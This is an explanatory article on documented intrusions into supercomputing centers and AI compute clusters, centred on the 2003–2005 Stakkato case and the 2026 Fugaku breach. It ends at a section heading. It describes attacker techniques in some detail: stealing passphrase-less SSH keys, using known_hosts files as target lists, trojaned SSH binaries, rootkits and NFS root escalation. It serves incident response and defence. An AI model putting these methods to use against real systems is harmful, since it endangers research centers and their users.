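# Documented intrusions into supercomputing centers and AI compute clusters

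## What is there to attack in a supercomputer or an AI cluster?

A supercomputer is a high-performance computing (HPC) system made of hundreds or thousands of linked machines that work together on one large job, such as a climate simulation. An AI cluster is similar but is built around the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run machine-learning models. Universities, public laboratories and companies operate both, and many let outside users connect over the internet because such expensive machines have to serve many projects. Intruders have used the same route since at least 2003. They have taken passwords, computing time and data, and some centers have closed for days or weeks as a result.

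In the latest large case, the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced on 16 November 2026 that someone had broken into Fugaku, the country's flagship supercomputer. RIKEN had already shut the machine down and gave no date for its return to service, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026).

### One job, from laptop to storage

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an HPC system into access, management, computing and storage zones, and a single job uses all four.

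A climate researcher who wants to run a simulation connects from her laptop to a login node, a machine she shares with other users. There she gets a shell, a command line where she can type any command she likes, and uses it to prepare her program. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing center in Berkeley, gave several thousand researchers this kind of access when *Instrumented SSH* (Campbell and Lant, 2009) described its security. A computing center can't restrict its users to a few buttons, as a bank can with its online customers, because scientists bring their own code.

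This makes the login node the obvious way in for an intruder. Anyone with the researcher's password can use her command line, and can often see which commands and jobs other users are running. Intruders can also try the web portals that many centers run, or the machines for large file transfers, which centers often place outside ordinary firewalls that would slow them down. The Fugaku intruder got in through a public web page that displayed the machine's status.

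The researcher's job then goes to the scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to compute nodes. The scheduler runs in the management zone alongside the tools that configure every other machine in the system, on servers that ordinary users have no reason to log in to. It needs high privileges because it starts programs for all users, and an intruder who takes control of it gets those privileges.

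The compute nodes run users' jobs. A system may have a handful of them or tens of thousands, and users normally reach them only through the scheduler. An intruder can steal computing time here. Guo and colleagues explain that such misuse is hard to spot partly because compute nodes may, for speed, read and write each other's memory directly, which bypasses the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its protections. Centers also prefer to spend their budgets on performance, and security tools get what remains.

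Jobs read their input from shared storage and write their results there. The same storage usually holds each user's home directory, a personal folder that looks the same from every node. An intruder may find unpublished research, patient records or a company's designs in it. Fugaku, for example, serves industrial and military research. The storage system mostly relies on the nodes to enforce file permissions, so a rogue machine that attaches to the file system controls everything on it. Deletion can be as bad as theft because many centers do not back up users' data by default.

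### Passwords, keys and the list of other machines

Users generally reach a login node through SSH, the standard encrypted way to log in to a remote machine. They authenticate with either a password or a key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked files. The user copies the public key to the server and keeps the private key secret. At login, the user's computer signs a message with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper cannot intercept it, but anyone who copies the private key file can log in as the user.

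A passphrase protects a stolen private key by encrypting it, so the thief has to guess the passphrase before they can use the file. How long this takes depends partly on the file's format. Latacora's *The default OpenSSH key encryption is worse than plaintext* (2018) describes how weakly OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, protected key files in its older format. A thief could test guesses on their own computer by checking each one against the public key. People tend to reuse passphrases they have to remember, so a correct guess might open other accounts too. The format OpenSSH introduced in 2013 makes each guess much slower.

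Many users set no passphrase on their SSH private keys. Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006), in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, collected SSH settings from 173 machines whose users or administrators had agreed to run a script. Of the 447 private keys they found, 276 (61.7%) had no passphrase. Twenty years later, GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) reported that the Fugaku intruder had gathered 430 keys from users' home directories, 233 of them (54.2%) without a passphrase. The percentages are weak evidence of a trend because the first sample came from volunteers and the second from an intrusion, but neither is a reason to rely on passphrases.

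An intruder who steals an SSH key still needs to know which servers accept it, and the user's known_hosts file often lists them. When a user first connects to a server, her SSH program stores the server's name and public key in this file so that it can recognize an impostor on the next visit. An intruder who controls her account can use the file as what Schneier (2005), in *The Potential for an SSH Worm*, called a "hit-list of follow-on targets".

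Schechter and colleagues measured how long that list was. The 2,477 accounts in their study pointed to 12,035 different addresses, and about half of the accounts listed at least one machine on a distant network. Assuming an attacker could break into every SSH server on the list, they then followed the entries outward from each machine. In the median case, two steps led to more than a hundred machines and three steps to thousands. Finding as many machines by trying random addresses would have taken hundreds of thousands of attempts or more, enough to set off alarms.

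That is an upper bound, because a real intruder has credentials for only some of the machines. In the 2005 mailing-list thread *known_hosts vulnerability?*, an OpenSSH developer called the publicity "a little overblown". He pointed out that an intruder could find the same names in a user's command history, or replace the SSH program and collect both passwords and destinations. But he agreed that large laboratories had a problem, because their users reused passwords and left unprotected keys on many machines.

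### Root, trojaned SSH and rootkits

An ordinary account can read its owner's files and run its owner's jobs. The administrator account on a Linux or Unix machine, called root, can read and change everything. Using a software flaw or a bad setting to get from an ordinary account to root is called privilege escalation. It matters more on a cluster than on a single server because the machines in a cluster trust one another and share storage. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root on one compute node may amount to root on all of them. The Swedish incident responder Leif Nixon said in a 2013 talk, *Our Current Threat Environment*, that intruders in the research community almost always became root through known flaws that already had patches, or with stolen root passwords.

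An intruder with root access can install a trojaned SSH, an altered copy of the SSH program that works normally but also records the passwords or keys that pass through it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the program handles the password before encrypting it or after decrypting it. In 2011, Nixon found a trojaned SSH on Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo. It wrote the passwords to a file among the keyboard layouts, where few administrators would look.

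The intruder may add a rootkit, software that hides files, processes and network connections from the administrators. The rootkit that Nixon describes from the Stakkato intrusions of 2003–2005 also captured every password that anyone typed and left a hidden way back in. Administrators can't trust an infected machine's own list of what is running on it. Other sources of evidence also have gaps. Intruders can delete logs, and detection systems often raise false alarms, according to a USENIX article on *Catch-22*, a 2025 study of compromised SSH servers.

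### Why one stolen account endangers other centers

Many researchers hold accounts at several centers because they apply for computing time wherever they can get it. To move data between centers, a user may leave a private key in her home directory at one of them. Anyone with root access on a node that mounts the directory can usually read the key. Schechter and colleagues found four machines in their sample that each had more than 100 users and more than 1,000 known destinations, and inferred that people used them as gateways to other machines. A user who keeps her key on her own laptop is still at risk if she lets a gateway forward signing requests to it, because an intruder on the gateway can also send requests and log in elsewhere as her.

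Campbell and Lant describe a cycle at NERSC in which an attacker logs in with stolen credentials, tries to become root, steals other users' credentials and jumps to the next system. They call stolen credentials the most common threat to the center and say such attacks are extremely hard to detect because the attacker logs in as a legitimate user. Nixon said that 90% of incidents began with stolen or weak SSH credentials. His slides include no incident counts, so the figure is best read as an experienced practitioner's estimate.

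Responsibility for the keys is hard to assign. RIKEN's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), the security white paper for Fugaku, makes the center responsible for the machine, its software and its network, and makes users responsible for their own accounts and credentials. The keys stolen in the breach were stored at RIKEN but gave access to systems at other institutions, and RIKEN had to ask its users to disable them there. Kyoto University decided on the day the news broke to require a second proof of identity for its own supercomputer, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia.

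### AI clusters and cloud accounts

There is no sharp distinction between a supercomputer and an AI cluster. NIST describes HPC systems as "fundamental computing infrastructure" for training large AI models (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *NIST draft recommends cybersecurity controls for 'high-performance computing systems'*). RIKEN has both the Fugaku supercomputer and an AI machine called RIKYU, which has 400 compute nodes and 1,600 GPUs (RIKEN, 2026).

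An AI cluster often has a different entry point. Its users may submit work through a web dashboard or a framework such as Ray, which spreads AI and other Python programs over many machines. These services are designed to run submitted code, so if the operator leaves one open to the internet without a login, an intruder who knows the address can run code on it without a stolen password or a software flaw in the usual sense.

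AI clusters also hold different things from university supercomputers. During training, a cluster regularly saves checkpoints, files containing the model's current parameters, so that training can resume after a crash. A late checkpoint is close to the finished model, so someone who copies it gets the result of months of computing without paying for it. AI jobs also tend to carry access tokens, strings that let a program fetch code, datasets or stored files without a person typing a password. An intruder can use these tokens to reach other systems, much as they can use private keys found on a university supercomputer.

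An intruder can exploit a cloud account even if it has no existing cluster. The customer or the customer's software sends the provider an access key with a request, and the provider creates the machines and bills the account. An intruder whose stolen key has enough permissions can order the most expensive GPUs, up to the provider's limit, and the owner may learn of it from the bill. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, saw the cryptocurrency-mining group TeamTNT as a sign that attackers were interested in pooled computing power. In 2020 the group's malware stole Amazon cloud credentials as it spread by itself from machine to machine.

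### Why thieves mine Monero

Computing time is hard to resell discreetly, but cryptocurrency mining turns it into money without a buyer. Miners compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. Specialized chips have long dominated Bitcoin mining, so an ordinary processor earns almost nothing from it. Monero's developers chose a puzzle that favors general-purpose processors with plenty of memory, like those in compute nodes. Monero also conceals senders, recipients and amounts, so investigators can't follow the coins as they often can with Bitcoin. The work splits easily over any number of machines, and a thief who loses a few of them loses only the income from those machines. Most importantly, the thief doesn't pay for the hardware or electricity, so mining can be profitable even when it would lose money for an honest operator.

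Attackers have motives other than mining. Nixon sorted them into bounty hunters, who want bragging rights; resource hoarders, who want storage, bandwidth or processors; hacktivists; and nation states. He put only a question mark next to nation states.

### What counts as documented

A case counts as documented if it has at least one of the following: a statement from the victim, a report by a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a court record, or evidence published by a named researcher. News reports are useful for relaying this evidence, but they can combine separate events into one.

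In May 2020, for example, several European centers went offline within days of each other. SecurityWeek quoted the CSIRT of EGI, a federation of research data centers, as describing two incidents "that may or may not be correlated". Intruders were using stolen SSH credentials to move between victims, and some of the machines mined Monero. EGI (2020) said that mining malware had turned up "in some instances". By the end of the month, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, said in *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) that the attacks on nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centers, including British ones, involved mining. But the University of Edinburgh, whose ARCHER supercomputer was among the first to go offline, had called reports of mining there "incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).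 ARCHER's operators did confirm that its login nodes had been exploited, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Even the better kinds of evidence have limits. Victims can revise their early accounts. RIKEN's first report on Fugaku put fixing an exploited software vulnerability at the top of its list of remedies, but less than three weeks later RIKEN said the intruder had instead exploited a combination of settings. Court cases cover only what prosecutors can prove. In the Stakkato case, a court convicted a teenager of six intrusions, while Nixon counted more than 1,000 compromised sites.

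Across the main cases, the way in is usually better established than the purpose.

| Year | Target | Way in | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | More than 1,000 sites, including supercomputing centers (Stakkato) | Stolen accounts, then trojaned SSH | Passwords and further access; theft of Cisco source code | Nixon; Schechter and colleagues |
| 2011 | Titan, University of Oslo | Probably a stolen user account and an unpatched flaw | Password theft | Nixon |
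| From late 2011 | Systems in six countries, including the Dutch telecom company KPN | Trojaned SSH and stolen passwords | Password theft; wider aim unclear | Nixon |
| 2020 | Academic data centers in Europe | Stolen SSH credentials | Monero mining on some machines; relays for the intruders' traffic | EGI's CSIRT, through SecurityWeek |
| 2020 | ARCHER, University of Edinburgh | Exploitation of the login nodes | Unknown; the university denies mining | University statements, through The Block and Infosecurity Magazine |
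| 2020 | Cloud servers (TeamTNT) | Self-spreading malware | Mining; theft of Amazon cloud credentials | CERT-EU |
| From 2023 | Ray clusters open to the internet (ShadowRay) | Job interface without a login | Mainly mining | Security researchers |
| 2026 | Fugaku, RIKEN | Public status page and a combination of settings | Unknown; the intruder collected 430 keys and tried some on other systems | RIKEN, through GameBusiness.jp |

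## How did one intruder get into the TeraGrid and over a thousand other sites?

An intruder who used the name Stakkato broke into universities, supercomputing centers, military sites and companies in the United States and Europe between August 2003 and March 2005. Investigators traced him to Uppsala, Sweden, where he had started as a teenager. He stole a researcher's password at one site, used it to log in at another, and stole more passwords there. *FBI Major Case 216* (Ricker, Barlow and Adams, 2008), a case study of the investigation, reports that participants put the total cost in the millions of dollars. Most of that was staff time spent investigating, warning other sites and repairing machines. The case occupied 50 federal agents at its peak, and it worried the FBI and the US Departments of Energy and Defense because at first it seemed quite possible that a foreign state was responsible.

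### A shared facility with shared users

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the TeraGrid, a network of American supercomputing centers that researchers could use as a single facility. McLaughlin, who reported on a talk by one of the investigators, wrote that it had 11 sites. They included the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois.

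*Unique Challenges for Incident Response in a Grid Environment* (Barlow and Sharma, 2007) explains why NCSA found such a network hard to defend. The centers served the same users. They ran similar hardware and a common set of software, so a flaw at one was likely to exist at others. Every machine had a public internet address, partly because the nodes of one cluster had to reach those of another. The centers did not control the office computers people connected from, and some centers monitored their own systems more closely than others.

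In April 2004, NSF official Sangtae Kim said that hackers had entered systems at partner institutions but none that made up the TeraGrid itself (Roberts, 2004, *Hackers breach supercomputer centers*). Barlow and Sharma later described a large attack "across the TeraGrid" that targeted login nodes. Their account is better evidence because NCSA's responders had worked on the case, while Kim was speaking in its first weeks.

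### From one password to the next site

Nixon, who worked at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) in Linköping, later described the intruder's method step by step. His account closely matches *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus*, a bulletin that Stanford's computing department, ITSS, issued on 10 April 2004, while the attacks were still going on.

If a researcher logged in to a supercomputing center from a university machine where the intruder had replaced the SSH program, the trojaned program sent him the password, and he could then log in to the center as that researcher. He also guessed passwords from stolen password files and, Stanford's staff believed, read others from unencrypted network traffic.

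Once inside, he turned off the record of his commands. He looked for the administrators' accounts and for machines that shared files. He also tried the stolen account on other machines and noted which operating system each one ran. Nixon advised anyone playing the intruder that there is bound to be an old, forgotten machine somewhere.

If a machine lacked patches, the intruder used one of several published attacks to become root. Stanford ITSS's bulletin listed flaws in Linux and Solaris, Sun's version of Unix. Someone had published an attack on one of the Solaris flaws two days before the bulletin came out. If a machine was up to date, he instead ran a password-guessing program, which could slow it enough that users complained.

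Once the intruder had root on one machine, he could sometimes use shared storage to get root on others. Many sites shared files through NFS, the usual Unix system for this. A careful administrator sets an NFS server to ignore root privileges from other machines, but some administrators hadn't done this. At those sites, the intruder could leave a program on the shared storage that gave root powers to whoever ran it, then log in to another machine with an ordinary account and run the program.

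Elsewhere he tried to take over an administrator's account and change the software that the whole site used. *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (Markoff and Bergman, 2005), a New York Times report, explained that at many sites tens or hundreds of users ran the same copy of SSH from a single computer, so replacing that copy collected all their passwords. If he couldn't replace the shared copy, he put a trojaned one in a user's home directory, preferably an administrator's, since administrators type root passwords. On some Linux machines he also installed the SucKIT rootkit.

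The users then typed their passwords for other centers into the trojaned program. The intruder also found more places to try in their known_hosts files, which Barlow and Sharma say he always checked.

The sources disagree on how much of this he automated. Markoff and Bergman's experts admired his system for automating password theft, while Barlow and Sharma noted "not very many automated tools" and great persistence. Both can be right, since the trojaned SSH programs collected passwords unattended but he seems to have done much of the breaking in by hand.

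### What Stanford's users and administrators noticed

Stanford's first clues came from ordinary use of the machines. Many computers show users the time of their last login, and some users saw times when they had not logged in. Others complained that the machines were slow. Administrators saw runs of failed logins from other universities. Some machines produced errors when they restarted, because the intruder had installed a rootkit that didn't match their version of the operating system.

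A log extract in the bulletin shows why disabling accounts one at a time could not keep him out when he had a stock of them. In about twenty seconds, he tried two accounts from a remote machine, both already disabled because administrators knew he had the passwords, and then got in with a third that they didn't know was compromised.

Stanford ITSS told administrators to take compromised machines offline and rebuild them completely, because a clean result from a rootkit detector did not prove a machine was clean. It also judged, correctly as it turned out, that the attacker was choosing academic and high-performance computing sites on purpose. Wagner and Naraine's *Stanford's Linux Supercomputers Compromised* relayed a Washington Post report of a concerted attack on as many as 20 institutions, but also quoted two outside security experts who thought it might be a coincidence, since such machines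 always attract intruders.

### San Diego, spring 2004

In December 2003, Abe Singer, a security manager at SDSC, explained why the center used no firewalls in *Life Without Firewalls* (Singer 2003), an article in the USENIX magazine *;login:*. He reported that the center had just gone almost four years without an intrusion on the machines its staff managed. It had several thousand systems and about 6,000 users, only 300 of them on site. Singer relied on standard configurations that software restored every night, central log storage, separate credentials for administrators, and prompt patching.

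The break-in came a few months later. Singer described it with unusual candor in *tempting fate*, a February 2005 follow-up in the same magazine, and counted six mistakes by the center.

One morning in late March 2004 he received an automatic email about a failed attempt to run a command as root. The attempt came from the account of an SDSC administrator, who confirmed by phone that he hadn't made it. Worse, it took place on the machine SDSC used to configure its other machines, which accepted root commands from it.

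Singer worked backward through the logs and found that a user had logged in to SDSC from a collaborating site, where the intruder had intercepted the password. Within a minute the intruder logged in to the same account from a cable modem in the Pacific Northwest, then tried one SDSC system after another. He gained root access on a workstation, worked out who could use the management machine, and took over one of those accounts to reach it. He got no further because SDSC's administrators needed a separate credential to run commands as root, and his failed attempt to do so set off the email.

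SDSC's staff had already patched the flaw that Singer thinks gave the intruder root on the workstation, but they had not restarted the machine, so the old code was still running. A couple of days later they found a second machine that he had broken into through a different flaw, and again somebody had installed the patch without restarting. They decided to patch and restart every machine with that version of Solaris. That weekend he became root on a machine with a newer version. The staff then began restarting everything, but at midnight they left a few specialized machines for the people who ran them to restart in the morning. He broke into one of these before it was restarted and used it to send an insulting email to every address he could find at the center and at the University of California, San Diego.

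In a public statement on 8 April, SDSC (2004) said that the intruder had access to a number of systems over four days, that staff detected his activity quickly each time and monitored it, and that there were no major interruptions. The center had reinstalled the affected systems and made users with weak passwords change them. Singer's details support much of this. Only eight of several hundred machines suffered root compromises, and automated installation put each back in service in under two hours.

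According to his full account, a spokesman had told a newspaper that the intruder had reached only perimeter systems. The day after the article appeared, the intruder gained root access to the login node of one of SDSC's supercomputers. He sent its users a message quoting the article, then shut the node down to prove he had reached the infrastructure. SDSC changed the passwords of several thousand users. It never brought that supercomputer back, since the machine was due for retirement within weeks.

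Singer learned of other losses only from colleagues elsewhere. Staff at one university found a password-guessing program running on their cluster against what looked like a piece of SDSC's password file, which included Singer's encrypted password. Someone at another university found a copy of his email inbox, with messages dated a couple of weeks after the cleanup.

It took him a few more weeks to work out how the intruder had read his mail. SDSC's file server accepted requests from ordinary programs without checking the user identity they claimed, so anyone with an unprivileged account on a machine that could reach the server could read and change other users' files. The attack was an old one, but SDSC's previous server had been immune to it, and the staff had assumed that the new one was too. Before they could fix the problem, the intruder erased a couple of home directories, and SDSC disconnected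 itself from the internet until it had changed the setting that had allowed the attack.

The claim of quick detection is true of the first root compromises, which set off alarms or left obvious traces, but not of the file server, where the intruder didn't need root access.

### Would a firewall have helped?

A firewall filters network connections, usually by their address and type. Singer argued that a firewall at SDSC would have had to allow SSH, because most of SDSC's users worked at other institutions. The intruder also used SSH, with valid passwords and often from the same outside machines as the real users, so a firewall would not have blocked him.

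When Singer explained the break-in to Marcus Ranum, a well-known firewall designer, Ranum answered, "aw crap, transitive trust, gets 'em every time." Transitive trust means that trust passes along a chain. If San Diego accepts users from one university, and that university accepts users from another, then San Diego also relies on the security of the second university, whose machines its staff have never seen. Adding a firewall at San Diego would not have changed this.

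Stanford's staff saw more use for filtering. They suggested restricting the addresses from which people could connect to unpatched machines, and thought even loose rules would give some protection. At San Diego, such a rule might have blocked the login from the cable modem, but the intruder could have connected from the collaborating site, which he had already compromised. Singer believed the intruder had also exploited an unpatched file-transfer service on the supercomputer's login node, which should not have been running. A firewall might have helped more there if the attack came from outside rather than from one of the SDSC accounts the intruder already held.

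Singer's conclusion therefore seems right about how the intruder first got in, but less certain about some of what he did afterward. The file server also shows that the problem extended inside the network. In 2003 Singer had described a rule that the server would communicate only with machines the center managed and considered secure, but the intruder had stolen the passwords of some of those machines' users.

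Intruders could exploit trust between people in the same way. Barlow and Sharma describe another incident on the TeraGrid, in which an intruder took over a network administrator's desktop and used the administrator's instant-messaging account to ask colleagues for the root password to a login node. One colleague kept the intruder talking, joked about posting the password on a blog, and refused to share it. The real administrator came back online during the conversation and had no idea what it was about.

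### New passwords by mail, stolen again

NSC in Linköping responded to its first intrusions much more drastically than most sites, disabling every account on all its systems and sending out new passwords in paper letters, but the intruder was back within a week. On 16 June 2004, Nixon (2004) told the center's users in *Security breach* that someone had been logging in with stolen passwords and had gained higher privileges in a couple of cases. The passwords apparently came from people who had connected from compromised computers at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg.

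On the afternoon of 22 June, NSC staff detected another intrusion. The intruder had apparently entered through an account whose brand-new password he had also stolen, as Nixon (2004) told users two days later in *Yet another intrusion*. The notice was delayed because NSC had disconnected from all other networks while it examined every machine, and so could not reach its users.

A new password sent by letter could still be stolen when the user typed it into the SSH program on her own machine, if that program had stolen the old one. Cleaning NSC's own systems would not remove this source of the problem, so NSC asked all users to check their SSH programs. Most users had to ask someone else to do this for them.

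A thunderstorm had also taken the systems down a couple of hours before a wave of intrusions, probably the one of 22 June. Nixon (2004) reported in *System status* on 29 June that one machine would return shortly, with another round of passwords sent by mail, and that the large Linux cluster Monolith was still down for analysis. Monolith returned to full service on 9 July (Karlsson, 2004, *Monolith is once again back in service*), 23 days after the first notice. This disrupted researchers' work far more than the San Diego incident, which involved eight machines, although the intruder did nothing at NSC as spectacular as shutting down a supercomputer.

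### Cisco's source code

The most famous theft of the case was of source code from Cisco, a leading maker of the routers that direct internet traffic. In May 2004, security specialists from the supercomputing centers were watching the intruder when they saw him capture passwords to Cisco computers, which a legitimate user had typed on a machine with a trojaned SSH program. Markoff and Bergman report that the specialists warned Cisco, but the intruder took the code almost immediately, before the company could respond.

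The code was from IOS, the operating system of Cisco's routers, and part of it soon appeared on a Russian website. According to techpartner.news, the thief had posted about 2.5 of the 800 megabytes on a chat channel to prove he had the code. One investigator guessed that he had stolen it to gain standing in the chat rooms he visited. Cisco said the publication did not put its customers at greater risk, and a year later Markoff and Bergman knew of no evidence that anybody had used the code in an attack.

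Showing off would also fit his behavior elsewhere. He broke into the computer of a geophysics graduate student at Berkeley and sent her taunting emails, boasting that he had stolen F-18 blueprints from a naval air station. A Navy spokesman said any attempted breach there was too minor to have generated a report. The White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico confirmed unauthorized access but said he had obtained only weather forecasts. His own claims are therefore poor evidence of what he took. He did erase the student's files and a year and a half of her email. She thought she might have provoked him by calling him a "quaint hacker" in a message to administrators, whose mail he was reading.

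### How NCSA found him

The address in a victim's log usually belonged to another victim, so investigators had to trace each attack back one site at a time, contacting each site and having its machines examined to find the previous step. A team at NCSA did this by hand. According to McLaughlin's report on the talk by James Barlow, who headed NCSA's incident response, the trail led through several sites in the United States, then to computers in France and Croatia, and finally to Sweden. Markoff and Bergman wrote that American investigators traced the attacks through computers in as many as seven countries to the Uppsala university network.

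Investigators also used the compromised machines to watch the intruder. In May 2004 they put surveillance software on the University of Minnesota's network, which he was using as a base. Over two days they saw him try to break into more than 100 locations on the internet and gain root access at more than 50. They warned victims when they could, but at times he broke into new systems faster than anyone could secure the old ones.

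The intruder gave himself away by posting pictures of his computer screen online to show desktop patterns his girlfriend had designed. The team noticed the pictures while NCSA was monitoring his internet address and the FBI was working with the Swedish authorities toward an arrest. Open windows in the pictures showed that he was connected to a computer he had no right to use.

Swedish police confiscated his computer equipment and released him to his parents. He faced charges in March 2005 for breaking into university computers in Uppsala, and in May the FBI said the criminal activity appeared to have stopped. Tracing him had taken most of a year. In a 2011 talk, Barlow was still asking whether such work is worth a computing center's time. NCSA (2011) announced the talk as the story of a year-long investigation with the FBI, apparently this one. The argument for tracing the intruder in the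 Stakkato case is that nothing else had stopped him. The centers had spent months cleaning machines and changing passwords, but he moved to other machines and returned using different passwords.

### One conviction and an American indictment

A lower court in Sweden acquitted him. On 19 November 2007 the Svea Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal and convicted him of intrusions in 2004 at the universities of Linköping, Umeå and Uppsala, according to the NZ Herald. He was 19 by then. The court gave him a suspended sentence, which Nixon attributes to his age, and ordered him to pay damages.

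Reports differ on the damages and the number of counts. The Local's *FBI investigates Swedish hacker* (2007) puts the damages at 181,467 kronor, then about $28,100. Computerworld reported seven counts and damages of more than 200,000 kronor, with NSC among the recipients, while Nixon later spoke of six cases. By any of these figures, he paid a tiny fraction of what the intrusions cost. The defense lawyer called the guilty verdict "absolutely incredible". McLaughlin writes that the screen pictures led directly to the conviction, but the first court's acquittal suggests that the case was harder to prove than that.

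The Swedish judgment did not cover Cisco. A federal grand jury in California indicted him over that theft on 5 May 2009, when he was 21. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*, lists five counts. One was for breaking into Cisco's network on 12 and 13 May 2004, and two were for misappropriating its trade secrets. The other two were for intrusions in May and October 2004 at NASA's Ames Research Center and its Advanced Supercomputing Division, both in California. Each count carried up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

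He had denied attacking the American systems, and Sweden was unlikely to extradite him, according to *Swede Charged in Alleged Attacks on NASA, Cisco* (2009). The United States instead asked Sweden to take over the prosecution. Sweden agreed, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010) described the transfer as one of the few in a computer crime case in recent years. A Swedish prosecutor pointed out that he had been a juvenile at the time, The Register (2010) reported. Nixon's 2013 summary of the case mentioned only the earlier conviction. The Cisco and NASA charges are best treated as allegations.

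### How firm is the figure of 1,000 sites?

Nixon reports more than 1,000 sites in 18 months, and Ricker and colleagues give "over a thousand" for a slightly longer period. An NSC News (2006) report on an earlier talk by Nixon gave the number as "hundreds of sites", including the physics laboratory CERN, MIT, Stanford, US military installations and most Swedish universities. The investigators may have identified more victims after that talk. They may also have changed what they counted, since Ricker and colleagues include individuals' own machines, which would not usually count as sites.

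Neither source gives a list of victims or a method of counting. The two also aren't fully independent, because both come from people at affected centers who could have shared the same tally. The best check is the surveillance at Minnesota, which showed the intruder becoming root at more than 50 locations in two days. Those two days may have been unusually busy, but even at a much slower pace the intruder could have passed 1,000 in a year and a half. The figure is believable as an order of magnitude but shouldn't be read as an exact count.

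It is even less certain that one person was responsible for all the intrusions. In 2005 investigators still spoke of "a single intruder or a small band", and the FBI was looking for accomplices in Britain and elsewhere. In later accounts, NCSA and NSC staff name only Stakkato. The courts considered only a handful of the intrusions.

### What the sites concluded

Few people at the time thought the intrusions were new. Fisher (2004), in *Supercomputing Hacks Tread Familiar Path*, compared them to those of the Hannover hackers, West Germans who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and other sites in 1986. Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted the Hannover hackers, considered the two cases the same. He said "The silicon is fine" and blamed users who ought to have known better.

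Singer blamed SDSC's failure to fully follow its own rules. The center shortened its patch cycle from about a month and decided that restarting a machine to complete a patch mattered more than keeping it available. It also began to require administrators to use a hardware token as a second proof of identity on its critical machines. Singer thought that tokens for all users would cost too much in hardware and support. Limiting tokens to administrators was a reasonable way to protect the center's infrastructure, but it left several thousand researchers with passwords that an intruder could steal at any other site they used. SDSC continued to see occasional stolen accounts but no new root compromises.

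Barlow and Sharma gave three reasons for the intruder's success on the TeraGrid: sites generally trusted their users, they were slow to patch flaws that only someone with an account could exploit, and he made good use of accounts that worked in several places. The slow patching is easy to understand, because a flaw that any stranger can exploit over the internet looks more urgent. Singer's rules in 2003 had ranked patches partly by whether an attacker needed an account, but that distinction stops mattering once a stranger has a user's password.

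Most of the TeraGrid's own changes were meant to help its centers act together. The centers set up emergency contact lists and weekly calls about incidents. Because one person could have different usernames at different sites, they built a page where staff could look up all of a user's accounts. They also used a questionnaire to ask victims where else they used the same password and where they normally connected from.

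NCSA also described a database of successful SSH logins that could flag a user logging in from an unfamiliar place. One report from it covered 34,067 logins by 389 people. Only 1,094 of these used a password, while 18,842 used keys and 12,779 used host-based authentication, in which a server lets a user in because it trusts the machine she is connecting from.

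## Why did stolen SSH credentials keep working after 2005?

Other intruders kept using Stakkato's method after he stopped. In *Incident response training*, Wartel (2009) presented the same cycle as the typical incident to staff at Europe's research computing sites. His list of steps ended with "Go to step 1", and he noted that an attacker who could not yet become root might wait for a new flaw.

Researchers kept leaving many credentials for intruders to steal. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, a 2026 talk by a British incident commander, Davenport explains that researchers use SSH keys because typing a password every time they copy data or submit a job is tedious. Keys without a passphrase are the least tedious to use.

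### The known_hosts study and its partial fix

Schechter and colleagues began studying known_hosts files in early 2004 and heard about the supercomputer intrusions only late that year. When eWeek's *Researchers Reveal Holes in Grid* (2005) covered an early version of the study, the sample had 92 systems and more than 8,000 addresses. The published version covers nearly twice as many machines, and in this larger sample 61.7% of private keys had no passphrase. Accounts with an unprotected key listed 4,314 of the addresses, or 36%. An intruder in one of those accounts would have had a usable key and a list of places to try it, though not every server on the list would have accepted it. A few accounts would have been far more useful to an intruder than the rest, since 5% of the users had listed over three quarters of the addresses.

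SSH adds new entries at the end of the file, so the last ones are the most likely to still work. In 2004, logs at one victim showed SSH connections to the listed machines immediately after the intruder read the file. The researchers estimated that without such a list, a thief whose credentials worked on 1,000 distant accounts would need an average of more than two million random attempts to find the first one.

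The researchers proposed storing the addresses as hashes. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. SSH only has to check whether the server it is contacting is on the list, so it can hash that server's address and look for a match. It mixes a different random value into each entry, so an attacker has to work on every entry separately. They sent a draft of their paper to the OpenSSH developers on 15 February 2005, and OpenSSH 4.0, released on 9 March, included the feature.

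An intruder can still work out which address a hash stands for by trying possible addresses until one matches. IPv4, the older kind of internet address, has about 4.3 billion possible values, so this takes about two billion calculations on average. That might have slowed an attacker in 2005, but a modern graphics processor can do it in seconds. The attacker can also try nearby addresses first, because about 60% of the destinations in the study were in the same block of 65,536 addresses as the machine that listed them.

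The researchers had a stronger design that mixed the server's public key into the hash. An attacker would then have to contact each candidate server to test a guess, which might set off alarms. But SSH could no longer distinguish a known server with a changed key from one it had never seen. OpenSSH adopted the simplest design.

Administrators also had to turn hashing on, and OpenSSH 4.0 had no tool for converting all users' existing files at once. Six years later, *Credential wars* (Sharma and Krous, 2011), a talk from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, still listed unhashed known_hosts files among the factors that helped credential thieves. Hashing also doesn't protect against a trojaned SSH program.

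### Phalanx2 and the key thefts of 2008

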